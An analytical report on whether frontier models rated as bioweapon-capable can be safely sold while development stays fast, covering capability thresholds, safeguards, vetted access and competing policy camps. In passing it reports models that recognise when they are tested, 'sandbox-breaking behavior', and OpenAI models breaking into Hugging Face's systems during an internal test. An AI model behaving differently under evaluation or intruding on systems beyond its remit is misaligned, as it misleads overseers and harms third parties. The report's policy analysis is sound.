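# Whether fast AI development and open sale of bioweapon-capable models can be made safe

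## What the companies sell and what "bioweapon-capable" means

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build several of the most capable ones, called frontier models, and sell access to companies and the public. Biologists use them to review literature, analyse genetic data and plan experiments. Much of that work is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for medicine or to cause harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use, points out in The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* (2026) that the knowledge needed to make a bioweapon is also used to make vaccines.

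In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It had not been able to rule out that, without safeguards, the model would help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI have since put much stronger models on general sale, with safeguards, and are building even stronger ones. One argument is that companies cannot safely sell such models openly while developing AI this fast. Those who disagree think safeguards, checks on customers, defences outside the model or slower development could make it safe, and some of them think that wide access is itself a protection.

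In this report, "bioweapon-capable" describes a model that its developer treats as able, without safeguards, to give real help towards a biological weapon. This is a judgement about risk, and it can be correct even if nobody ever builds a weapon.

### Three ways of releasing a model

Under general access, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model. The company keeps the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) on computers it controls, and customers send requests and receive answers. The company can therefore monitor what people ask, change what the model will answer, or withdraw the model.

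Anthropic's strongest model on these terms is Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026 at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million of output. When a stranger uses Fable, filters block most biology research tasks and an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's equivalent is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) called the most capable model it had "ever broadly deployed".

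Vetted access means that the company checks who the customer is, then often lets the model refuse less. Companies tend to call this trusted access. Anthropic offers Fable's twin, Claude Mythos 5.2, to organisations that apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program or a parallel programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of Astra for biology and drug development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that applicants for it must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over which staff can log in. Government bodies apply by a separate route for approved biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence work. Google DeepMind also vets users for its advanced capabilities and monitors accounts, according to The Irish Times.

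In an open-weight release, by contrast, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Steven Adler, who once led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, explains in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025) that no safety limit on such a model can be permanent, because the person running it can remove the limit and the developer cannot recall the model. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish the weights of their strongest models, so the argument over open sale is about general access. Open-weight models matter to it mostly as competitors that may catch up.

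### How a developer decides that a model is dangerous

The procedure starts with a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer describes in advance, and a promise of stronger protections for any model that reaches it. Twelve companies had published policies built on this idea when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Under the ideal policy, which they take from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, if a measured sign of danger reaches a certain value, the safeguards must reach a certain measured strength. If they cannot, the company stops developing or releasing the model until they can.

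Anthropic first applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025. ASL-3 is a stricter set of safeguards and security measures, not a model score. Anthropic designed it for models that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to a press report reposted by Longterm Wiki.

Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, which it defines in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model.)

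- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it.
- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches this level if a well-funded team could use it in place of the rare, world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, all the way from design to use.

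Anthropic has reworded CB-2 since introducing it. The earlier wording covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an automated record of changes in company policies. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but it may have changed which models meet the threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but still placed it below CB-2. The older wording would arguably have covered a model that greatly speeds up a capable team without replacing the specialist.

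OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two roughly parallel levels. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. A High model requires safeguards before release, and a Critical model also requires them during development. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives expected their next models to reach High.

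Astra is OpenAI's first "Critical" model, as news reports often say, but that rating is for cybersecurity and does not concern biology. OpenAI defines the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems, or to plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack when given only a goal.

### What the tests can and cannot establish

The thresholds concern the model without its protections, so Anthropic did much of its testing of Mythos 5.1 on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that leads the model to refuse. Specialists in virology and biological defence worked through scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts alive could provide). Automated tests covered narrower tasks. On two of these tests, both long virology exercises, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic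 had decided that a score above 0.80 would be notable.

GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on a test of risky biological knowledge. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, reasoning that safety training may hide what a model knows. This raised the score to 85.0%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for a High rating. With that adjustment, the model passed the threshold in three of four tests, Infobae reports, and OpenAI kept the High rating.

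None of this comes close to watching an amateur make a weapon. "You can't test biology end to end," says Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank Rand, in The Irish Times, because a full test would require someone to build one. In cybersecurity, a tester can run the model on a simulated network and see what happens. In biology, even a partial equivalent requires slow, expensive laboratory work, and some experiments would be too dangerous to run. So developers test the model on parts of the process, infer from the results how dangerous it is overall, and then decide how to treat it without being able to confirm or rule out the danger.

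The companies have mostly decided to treat a model as dangerous when they cannot rule out that it is, which is very different from having shown that it is. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 recorded that the company could not rule out the relevant uplift. Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with the internet and other ordinary tools alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, went only slightly further at the time, saying "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". More than a year later, the company still hedges, and not quite consistently. In the summary of the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". A few pages later, it says it is difficult to know with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold and explains that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. After the test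 results, it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

A precautionary classification is some evidence of risk, because it means that a developer's own tests no longer provide the reassurance they did for earlier models. Adler reads the case of Claude Opus 4 this way, as an early-warning system going off, though he allows that Anthropic could be mistaken. Few people want to commit mass murder with a pathogen, and getting materials may be a bigger obstacle than getting knowledge. The classification is enough to start an argument from a serious possibility of disaster, but it does not support the stronger claim that amateurs with a chatbot can now make biological weapons.

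On CB-2, however, Anthropic does claim to know the answer. It determined that Mythos 5.1 falls short, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. But it holds this view "with some uncertainty" and restricted access to dual-use research biology anyway. Outsiders have trouble checking such a decision. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and noted that the decision depends on exercises with human participants, which are hard to repeat. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that the newer Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has never made clear what higher score would have changed its mind.

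### Where the leading models stand

The newest models are Anthropic's pair from November 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 from 30 October. Anthropic also treats two other models on general sale as having CB-1 capabilities: Opus 5, according to its July system card, and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub. OpenAI gave the biological rating in the table to Rosalind-6, but the rating also describes the model underlying Astra, which has the same weights.

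| Model | Who can use it | Developer's judgement in biology | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone, with most biology research blocked | Below CB-2; its predecessor, Fable 5.1, already counts as CB-1 | thezvi |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that Anthropic has checked | As for Fable 5.2 (same model) | thezvi |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anyone | CB-1 as a precaution, not CB-2 | Anthropic |
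| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anyone | CB-1 as a precaution | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Anyone | Same weights as GPT-Rosalind-6 | Infobae |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Organisations that OpenAI has approved | High, one level below Critical | Infobae |

Google DeepMind tests for biological risk and vets some users, but it is not in the table because The Irish Times gives no rating for its models that can be compared with the others.

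### The model and the product

Customers buy a model plus safeguards, and a company can change the safeguards without changing the model. OpenAI turned Astra into Rosalind-6 without further training, by changing which questions the model refuses and limiting who could use it. According to Infobae, Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on the test of risky biological knowledge, while Astra refused 29.2%. Anthropic made a similar change to Fable 5 after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology.

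The main kinds of safeguard are these:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests.
- Classifiers are separate programs that read questions and answers as they pass and block the dangerous ones, sometimes handing the conversation to a weaker model.
- Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns over time, so that the company can ban a user; Anthropic says it has blocked scientists on such grounds, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026).
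- Access controls exempt checked users from some of the filters and keep everybody else behind them.
- Bug bounties pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer in spite of its safeguards, and rapid-response teams then close the gap.
- Security against theft protects the weights, because a thief who had them could run the model with no filters at all.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the general approach as defence in depth, with containment during research, close monitoring inside the company, and further protections against misuse once the public has the model.

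On this basis, the companies can answer the charge that they are "selling bioweapon-capable models to anyone". They do not sell the model without safeguards to anyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the first Fable in June 2026, described it as a model "made safe for general use". Its latest announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), says the safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. The version with looser safeguards goes only to organisations that pass a check. The companies could also object that "capable" states as fact something they assume only as a precaution.

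Critics can start from the same statements. If the safeguards are what allows general sale, then by Anthropic's own reasoning the model should not be on general sale without them, and the case for selling it depends on the safeguards working. Any paying customer uses the same weights that the developer treats as dangerous, with filters in between. Those filters can fail, and a company can also leave them off. Over 11 months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon classifiers were off, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Those contractors were not the public, but a critic will ask why such an essential safeguard could be missing for so long.

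"Bioweapon-capable" is a fair description of the model weights, but it is misleading about what a member of the public can buy, because the companies sell access with safeguards. How misleading it is depends on how well those safeguards work, which is an empirical question.

### Speed, customers and acceptable risk

People who argue about all this tend to run three questions together, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

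How fast companies build stronger models would matter even if they sold nothing, since thieves can steal weights, staff use new models internally, and rivals copy what works. Pacing means slowing down on purpose until safety work catches up, which doesn't have to mean stopping. Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, said "Pacing is not like pausing" when describing longer testing before release in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

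A company could keep building at full speed but offer its strongest model only to customers it has vetted, leaving the public with a weaker one. Or it could build slowly and sell each model to everyone. The first policy costs revenue and excludes honest researchers who cannot pass the vetting. The second relies just as much on safeguards but allows more time to improve them.

Anthropic believes that its protections make the risk of a CB-1 catastrophe "low, but still not negligible". Whether that is acceptable depends on how low the risk is and who gets to decide. When Stelling and colleagues graded the policies of twelve companies, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Some of those policies have since changed. Neither a company nor a critic can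 show whether the company's pace and choice of customers are safe enough without first saying how much risk they would accept.

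## The argument that speed and open sale together rule out safety

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. The version below is a reconstruction from parts that various people have stated, often while arguing about something slightly different.

1. Frontier models can now give dangerous help towards a biological weapon.
2. Among a very large number of customers, a few intend mass harm.
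3. Safeguards leak, so some of those few will get the help.
4. A single success could kill an enormous number of people, and nobody could undo it.
5. Companies build each stronger model before they properly understand the last one, so the stakes rise faster than the safeguards improve.
6. Therefore no path that combines fast development with open sale is safe.

### Dangerous help, bad intentions and leaking safeguards

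Brent and McKelvey (2025) state the first premise in the title of their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI tester, is nearly as firm, writing in Lawfare that "we can no longer count on AI systems being too weak to be dangerous". The companies' precautionary ratings mean only that they cannot rule out the danger. Critics can still argue from this weaker premise, because a company that sells something it cannot rule out as dangerous risks other people's lives, even if nothing happens. But the weaker premise supports only a weaker conclusion, that open sale may be unsafe and nobody can yet show otherwise.

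The worry about public access is mostly about amateurs. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a reprint from The Economist, begins with a malicious person who has no scientific training. Genetic sequencing has made recipes for dangerous organisms widely available, and basic equipment costs a few hundred dollars online. This person still lacks practical skill, such as knowing why an experiment failed and what to change next time. Textbooks alone don't teach that, but a chatbot might. Amateurs have more to gain from a model than trained biologists, who already have much of this skill, and they are also the customers a company would turn away if it screened buyers.

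A company with hundreds of millions of customers almost certainly has a few who mean harm. Several people who work on biological risk mentioned Aum Shinrikyo to The Irish Times. This Japanese cult released a nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The weapon was chemical, but the cult wanted to kill strangers at random and was organised enough to try. More recently, University of Cambridge researchers found that militants from Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI tools, in some cases to design explosive devices.

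A contagious disease, unlike a bomb, would probably kill a group's own members and supporters. The number of people who would want to release one is therefore presumably much smaller than the number who want to kill, though probably not zero.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in 2025 that the company needs "near perfection" in its safeguards, and that even one failure in 100,000 would not be good enough, according to Fortune. No company claims to have reached that standard. RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop people from trying to develop weapons with AI, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. RAND proposes combining limits on access, screening of ingredients, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Its warning supports the premise that any single safeguard lets some misuse through, but it does not follow that a good combination would let through enough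 to matter.

### Why biology favours the attacker

The premise about catastrophe depends on attack being easier than defence. Forward Future's *The refusal nobody tests for* quotes a writer who fears that capable models could soon help people turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with easily obtained materials, while defence remains "a multi-year operational task in the best case".

In cybersecurity, a model that finds a flaw in a program can often help write the repair, and the program's maker can send it to every customer over the internet. After the release of a new disease, however, defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, develop a vaccine or treatment, test it on people, manufacture it and get it to billions of patients. AI may shorten the design work a great deal, but it does much less to speed up trials, manufacturing and distribution. Meanwhile, the disease spreads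 without any further effort from the attacker.

Attackers can also keep trying after they fail, and defenders may have no chance to recover from a single successful attack. A company that discovers a dangerous conversation can ban the user and fix the filter, but the user will already have the answer.

All of this applies only once an attacker has a working pathogen and a way to spread it. Until then, the attacker is the one doing slow physical work, which involves purchases and equipment that other people can notice. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, warns in the Hindustan Times article that getting genetic material into cells does not by itself produce a deadly agent. A successful attack could also be terrible without being a catastrophe, because a weapon that does not spread from person to person harms only the people it reaches directly.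 Most of the expected harm therefore comes from a small subset of attacks, which are probably the hardest to carry out.

### Coxon's case against speed

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

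Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons, Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). He thinks OpenAI's staff have not absorbed how much is at stake. He says Anthropic's staff understand the danger but believe no rival would be as careful, so they race to be first. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure on it, though not fake, and objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

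Coxon's appeal to other researchers comes closest to the premise about speed. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, which translated much of his thread into Croatian, reports his view that only extraordinary confidence that there is no better way forward could justify rushing to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values.

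He is a useful but limited witness to the pressure inside these companies. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. His warning about the future, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", is a prediction based on incentives.

Two senior colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The figure is his personal estimate of the chance of something that has never happened, and other serious researchers give far lower estimates.

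Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that sceptics have long suspected that such warnings make the companies' products seem all-powerful. That explanation fits Coxon badly, since he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still owns some in OpenAI. He could be sincere and still be wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired his courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

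The bigger problem for an argument about bioweapons is that Coxon mainly fears people will lose control of future AI systems. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he does not consider current systems a threat to civilisation, so his view does not support the claim that models now on sale offer dangerous biological help. His argument applies to biology only because a company that rushes its checks for one danger because of competition will probably rush its checks for others.

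He also told Axios that models now often recognise when somebody is testing them and reason about it. If a model is more careful about refusing during a test than with customers, its developer will overestimate the safeguards.

Company leaders answer the case against speed by arguing that stronger models tend to follow their users' intentions better, and they hope that such models will work out how to make later ones safe. On that view, slowing down also slows the safety work. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recently argued that safety needs stronger AI. But Pachocki also thinks that racing towards AI that improves itself is risky, and he favours voluntary steps and binding rules to slow the companies down.

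### Faster science, even when models refuse

There is another case against speed, and it would hold even if every model refused every dangerous request.

The argument starts from the premise that nobody today, not even a hostile expert, can make certain weapons, because the necessary science does not exist. For example, nobody knows how to make a disease that would kill all of humanity. If AI greatly speeds up biology, researchers will learn more about how diseases spread, how they kill and how the body resists them. They cannot learn all of that without also learning what a weapon-maker would need. Sooner or later, a hostile expert could use the published research to make one of these weapons without asking a model anything it would refuse.

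Suppose AI compressed a hundred years of progress in biology into ten. Knowledge that would otherwise have arrived in 2126 would arrive in 2036, and governments would have a tenth of the time to identify dangerous discoveries and respond to them.

Stricter filters do nothing about this danger, and vetting does little, because honest scientists in approved laboratories produce the knowledge. The danger therefore counts against fast development itself, whoever the customers are. It also counts against the popular argument that humanity needs very powerful AI soon to protect it from engineered pandemics. AI would make the underlying science more dangerous for some time before it was strong enough to give that protection.

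The argument shows only that the danger per year goes up and the time to react goes down. A fast decade might carry no more total danger than the slow century it replaced, particularly if AI does research more carefully than people do. Vaccines and detectors would also arrive sooner. The same reasoning would apply to anything that made biology faster, including a big increase in public research funding, which few people oppose on these grounds. Critics of AI can answer that institutions can adapt to a modest acceleration but not to a tenfold one. If so, the main question is how much AI really accelerates biology.

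### The premise about acceptable risk

Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. The premises describe what might happen, but calling a path unsafe means judging that the chance of it happening is too high, and none of the premises sets a limit on acceptable risk. They also leave out the obstacles between a model's dangerous answer and an epidemic, such as checks by companies that make DNA to order.

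To make the argument valid, critics must add the premise that the risk left over after every defence, inside and outside the model, is more than people should accept. But nearly everything the two sides disagree about is in that premise, and logic alone cannot settle it.

The words "no path" are also too strong. Evidence that today's filters fail can show that a company is on an unsafe path today, but not that every possible set of safeguards would fail, including ones nobody has built. Critics would find it easier to defend the narrower conclusion that no company has yet shown its own path to be safe. That would be enough to justify demanding better evidence from companies before they sell.

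### One feature or both

The argument has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, fast development and open sale are unsafe together, and a company might become safe by giving up either one. In the strong version, each is unsafe by itself.

People easily confuse these claims, partly because the first four premises do not mention speed. If dangerous help, bad intentions, leaks and catastrophic harm are enough to make open sale unsafe, then it is unsafe even when a company builds slowly, which is half of the strong claim. Anyone who holds only the weak claim must think that a longer gap between models could let companies find and repair most of the leaks and let governments prepare, so that open sale could become acceptable.

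Coxon's position and the argument about faster science both support the other half of the strong claim, that fast AI development is dangerous even if the models aren't sold to the public.

In practice a company may struggle to give up either speed or open sale without affecting the other. Sales help to pay for the next model, and the prospect of larger sales attracts investors. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. By then, Nolan reports, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A company that spends an extra three months on testing gives its rivals that time to win its customers.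 If vetted access reduced revenue, it would weaken this pressure, though a company with patient investors could continue at full speed for quite a while.

The main objection to restricting sales alone is that a company can stop selling its strongest model to the public and still use it internally, including to build the next one. The forecaster Eli Lifland has pointed out that delaying public access while allowing internal use may widen the gap between the models companies have and the models everybody else sees. Outsiders would then have less warning of what was coming, and fewer of them could look for faults.

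Internal use has already gone wrong. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Because no customer was involved, keeping the models off the market would not have prevented the break-in.

The objection is weaker for biology, however. Open sale adds the risk that a stranger with bad intentions will use the model, and strangers can't use a model that stays inside the company unless somebody steals it. Insiders and thieves remain a problem, but they are far fewer than customers. Restricting sales is therefore a reasonable response to the misuse of biology, though a poor one to the loss of control that worries Coxon.

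### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the premises fit together. **Every number in it is invented.** It assumes that

expected attacks a year = users × share who intend mass harm × share of those who get past the safeguards × share of those who then succeed.

Suppose a model has 1 billion users and 1 in 10 million of them intends mass harm, which makes 100 people. If 10% of them get past the safeguards, 10 people have dangerous help. If 0.1% of those succeed within a year, the expected number of attacks is 0.01, or roughly a 1% chance of an attack each year.

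The table starts from this case and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Calculation | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 people × 10% × 0.1% | 0.01 |
| The model is ten times as helpful | 100 people × 10% × 1% | 0.1 |
| Somebody publishes a way past the safeguards that works for everyone | 100 people × 100% × 0.1% | 0.1 |
| A physical control stops nine attacks in ten | 0.01 × 10% | 0.001 |
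| Only 100,000 vetted users, with full answers and a 5% success rate | 0.01 people × 100% × 5% | 0.0005 |

Vetted access does well here, even though vetted users get a model with no safeguards and are fifty times as likely to succeed, because there are 10,000 times fewer of them. If they are as likely as the public to have bad intentions, the chance that even one of them intends mass harm is only about 1%.

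But the share of ill-intentioned users might rise under vetting, because attackers might seek jobs in approved laboratories to get access, or a government with a weapons programme might apply through a respectable institute. If the share rose twentyfold, to 1 in 500,000, vetted access would be as dangerous as the original case. The public would presumably also keep a weaker model. If that model were a tenth as helpful, it would add 0.001 expected attacks, twice as many as the vetted users would add if their share of ill-intentioned users had not risen.

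Speed matters when the calculation covers several years. Suppose each year's new model doubles the success rate and nothing else changes. The expected number of attacks over five years is then 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16, or 0.31. With no improvement in the models, it would be 0.05. If the models improved but the company also halved the leaks every year, the total would again be 0.05. In this example, fast development adds no danger as long as safeguards improve at the same rate, and the premise about speed assumes that they won't.

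The example is simplified. It counts every attack by someone who used the model, including attacks that would have happened without it. If nine in ten successful attackers would have succeeded with the internet alone, the model adds 0.001 attacks a year instead of 0.01. The example also treats all attacks as equally bad and ignores customers who use the model to build defences. Accelerationists think that giving more people access to powerful models can reduce the risk.

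It also treats intention and ability as unrelated, which is probably wrong. The writer Forward Future quotes thinks people are safe largely because of "a negative correlation between intellectual capability and desire to commit catastrophic harm", which means that few people have both. While this holds, people with bad intentions are less likely to succeed than the average user would be. A good enough assistant might then do disproportionate damage by giving them the ability they lack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes a similar point using the typical American mass shooter, who has no particular expertise or resources. The risk depends heavily on whether AI would make a biological weapon a realistic choice for him, or only for somebody who already has a doctorate and a laboratory.

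Nobody knows the real values, and some of these guesses could be a hundred times too high or too low. The calculation helps show which disagreements matter, but it is too uncertain to use as an estimate of the danger.

### Objections

Many biologists doubt that today's chatbots help very much. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks their net effect on biological risk is relatively limited, according to Enikos's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He worries more about specialised models that learn directly from genetic data. If he is right, the premise about dangerous help is nearly false for products now on general sale, and because the calculation is a multiplication, a tiny uplift means a tiny added risk however many customers there are. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety is much more worried. He told *The Irish Times* in September that a "societal-scale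 bioweapon incident" was possible within a year.

The best laboratory evidence so far supports Endy's view, since beginners with AI did no better in a trial than beginners with only the internet. But an analysis by the non-profit SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models in that trial often gave wrong advice. Later models may make fewer mistakes, so later trials may have a different result.

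A related objection concerns the burden of proof. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* argues that private companies generally build what customers want, that history gives a strong reason to expect such products not to need regulation in advance, and that being able to imagine a catastrophe justifies nothing without data. Waiting for data is sensible for most products, because early accidents are small and people learn from them, but it works badly for rare disasters. If the invented 1% annual risk of an attack were correct, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without one. A decade without an attack would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and the first clear evidence of danger might be the disaster itself. Tests and near misses can provide data earlier, and the objection is strongest as a demand for more such data.

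The concern is about people who want to make a biological weapon but can't. The columnist at Forward Future admits to reacting that anybody who really wanted one would have made it by now, then concedes that this misses the point.

Defenders of open sale can also object to the word "safe". Nobody expects cars, medicines or laboratories to be free of risk, and by that standard every path would be unsafe, including one with no AI. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* treats even the release of downloadable weights as a matter of costs and benefits, though it does support arguing against companies that substantially weaken their safety commitments without publicly making a reasonable case. Weighing costs and benefits is the right way to think about safety, and it rules out any version of the argument that treats a nonzero risk as enough. But it doesn't settle who may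 accept the risk. Drivers choose to get into their cars, whereas most of the people who would die in an engineered pandemic would never have bought anything from Anthropic or OpenAI. That is one reason Coxon's complaint about private companies deciding alone has force even for somebody who thinks his fears are exaggerated.

Finally, refusing to sell can also cause deaths. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes new vaccines, new treatments and faster detection of outbreaks as benefits of the same advances that raise the risk of a global biological catastrophe. If restrictions delay a cure, people who would have lived will die, and their deaths matter as much as deaths from an attack.

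Suppose an attack would kill 1 million people. At 0.01 attacks a year, that is 10,000 expected deaths a year. If open sale saved 20,000 lives a year, that would exceed the expected deaths, although many people would reasonably accept a higher expected death toll to avoid the chance of a single enormous disaster.

The 20,000 can include only lives that vetted access would not also save. An established drug laboratory could probably pass a check. But vetting could cause considerable losses by shutting out students, small companies and independent scientists who could not pass, and by preventing discoveries for which nobody thought to request access. If the attack killed 100 million people instead, however, the expected deaths would rise to 1 million a year, and it is hard to see how selling to unvetted customers could save that many.

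## What different camps say a safe path would require

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that a successful biological attack would be a disaster, but they disagree about what a company must give up to make one unlikely enough: some of its speed, some of its customers, some of its model's knowledge, or nothing. The five positions below overlap, and people move between them. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for binding government tests in June 2026, and by September he also wanted the whole industry to slow down.

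### Keep selling, with better safeguards and binding tests

Amodei accepts most of the argument's premises. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he named biology as the kind of misuse that worries him most and conceded that "all models can be jailbroken". Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several relevant areas. He still thinks a company can sell such a model if it protects it with several layers of safeguards. Classifiers, one of these layers, account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering customers for some of Anthropic's models.

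Amodei also cites that cost in his case for a law. A company could save money by switching off its classifiers, and he pointed out that nothing required companies to keep them. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by cheating even though all would be better off if nobody cheated.

In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States regulate frontier models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Before June, he had asked mainly for laws that made companies disclose their tests, because he thought rules written before anyone understood the risks would probably miss them.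 In November he proposed letting regulators also block training and internal use, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Amodei says the best objection to his fears about biology, though he rarely hears it, is that the unskilled people who would gain most from a model's help are often disturbed and impatient, and may not stick with a project that takes months. He calls this "very flimsy protection" because ideological terrorists do plan for months, and the motive has to arise only once. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes possible, but he considers the risk serious over a few years and across millions of people.

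A regulator would face the same problem as the companies, because nobody can test the biological danger from start to finish. If it blocked every model that might help a novice, it would block the strongest models that Anthropic and OpenAI now sell. Testing the safeguards would work better, because testers can attack a filter thousands of times and count the failures without laboratory work. Someone would still have to decide how many failures are too many, and Amodei's essay gives no figure.

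Other critics distrust the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. That is slightly unfair, because the June proposal includes a request for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though a government may not grant it. In the same month, the White House imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos altogether. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that governments can use safety powers to discipline companies they dislike.

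### Keep the dangerous knowledge away from strangers

One camp accepts that safeguards leak, but argues that leaks matter much less if the publicly available model has little knowledge of dangerous biology, because a failed safeguard can expose only the knowledge the model has. On this view, a company could perhaps keep developing quickly and retain most of its customers.

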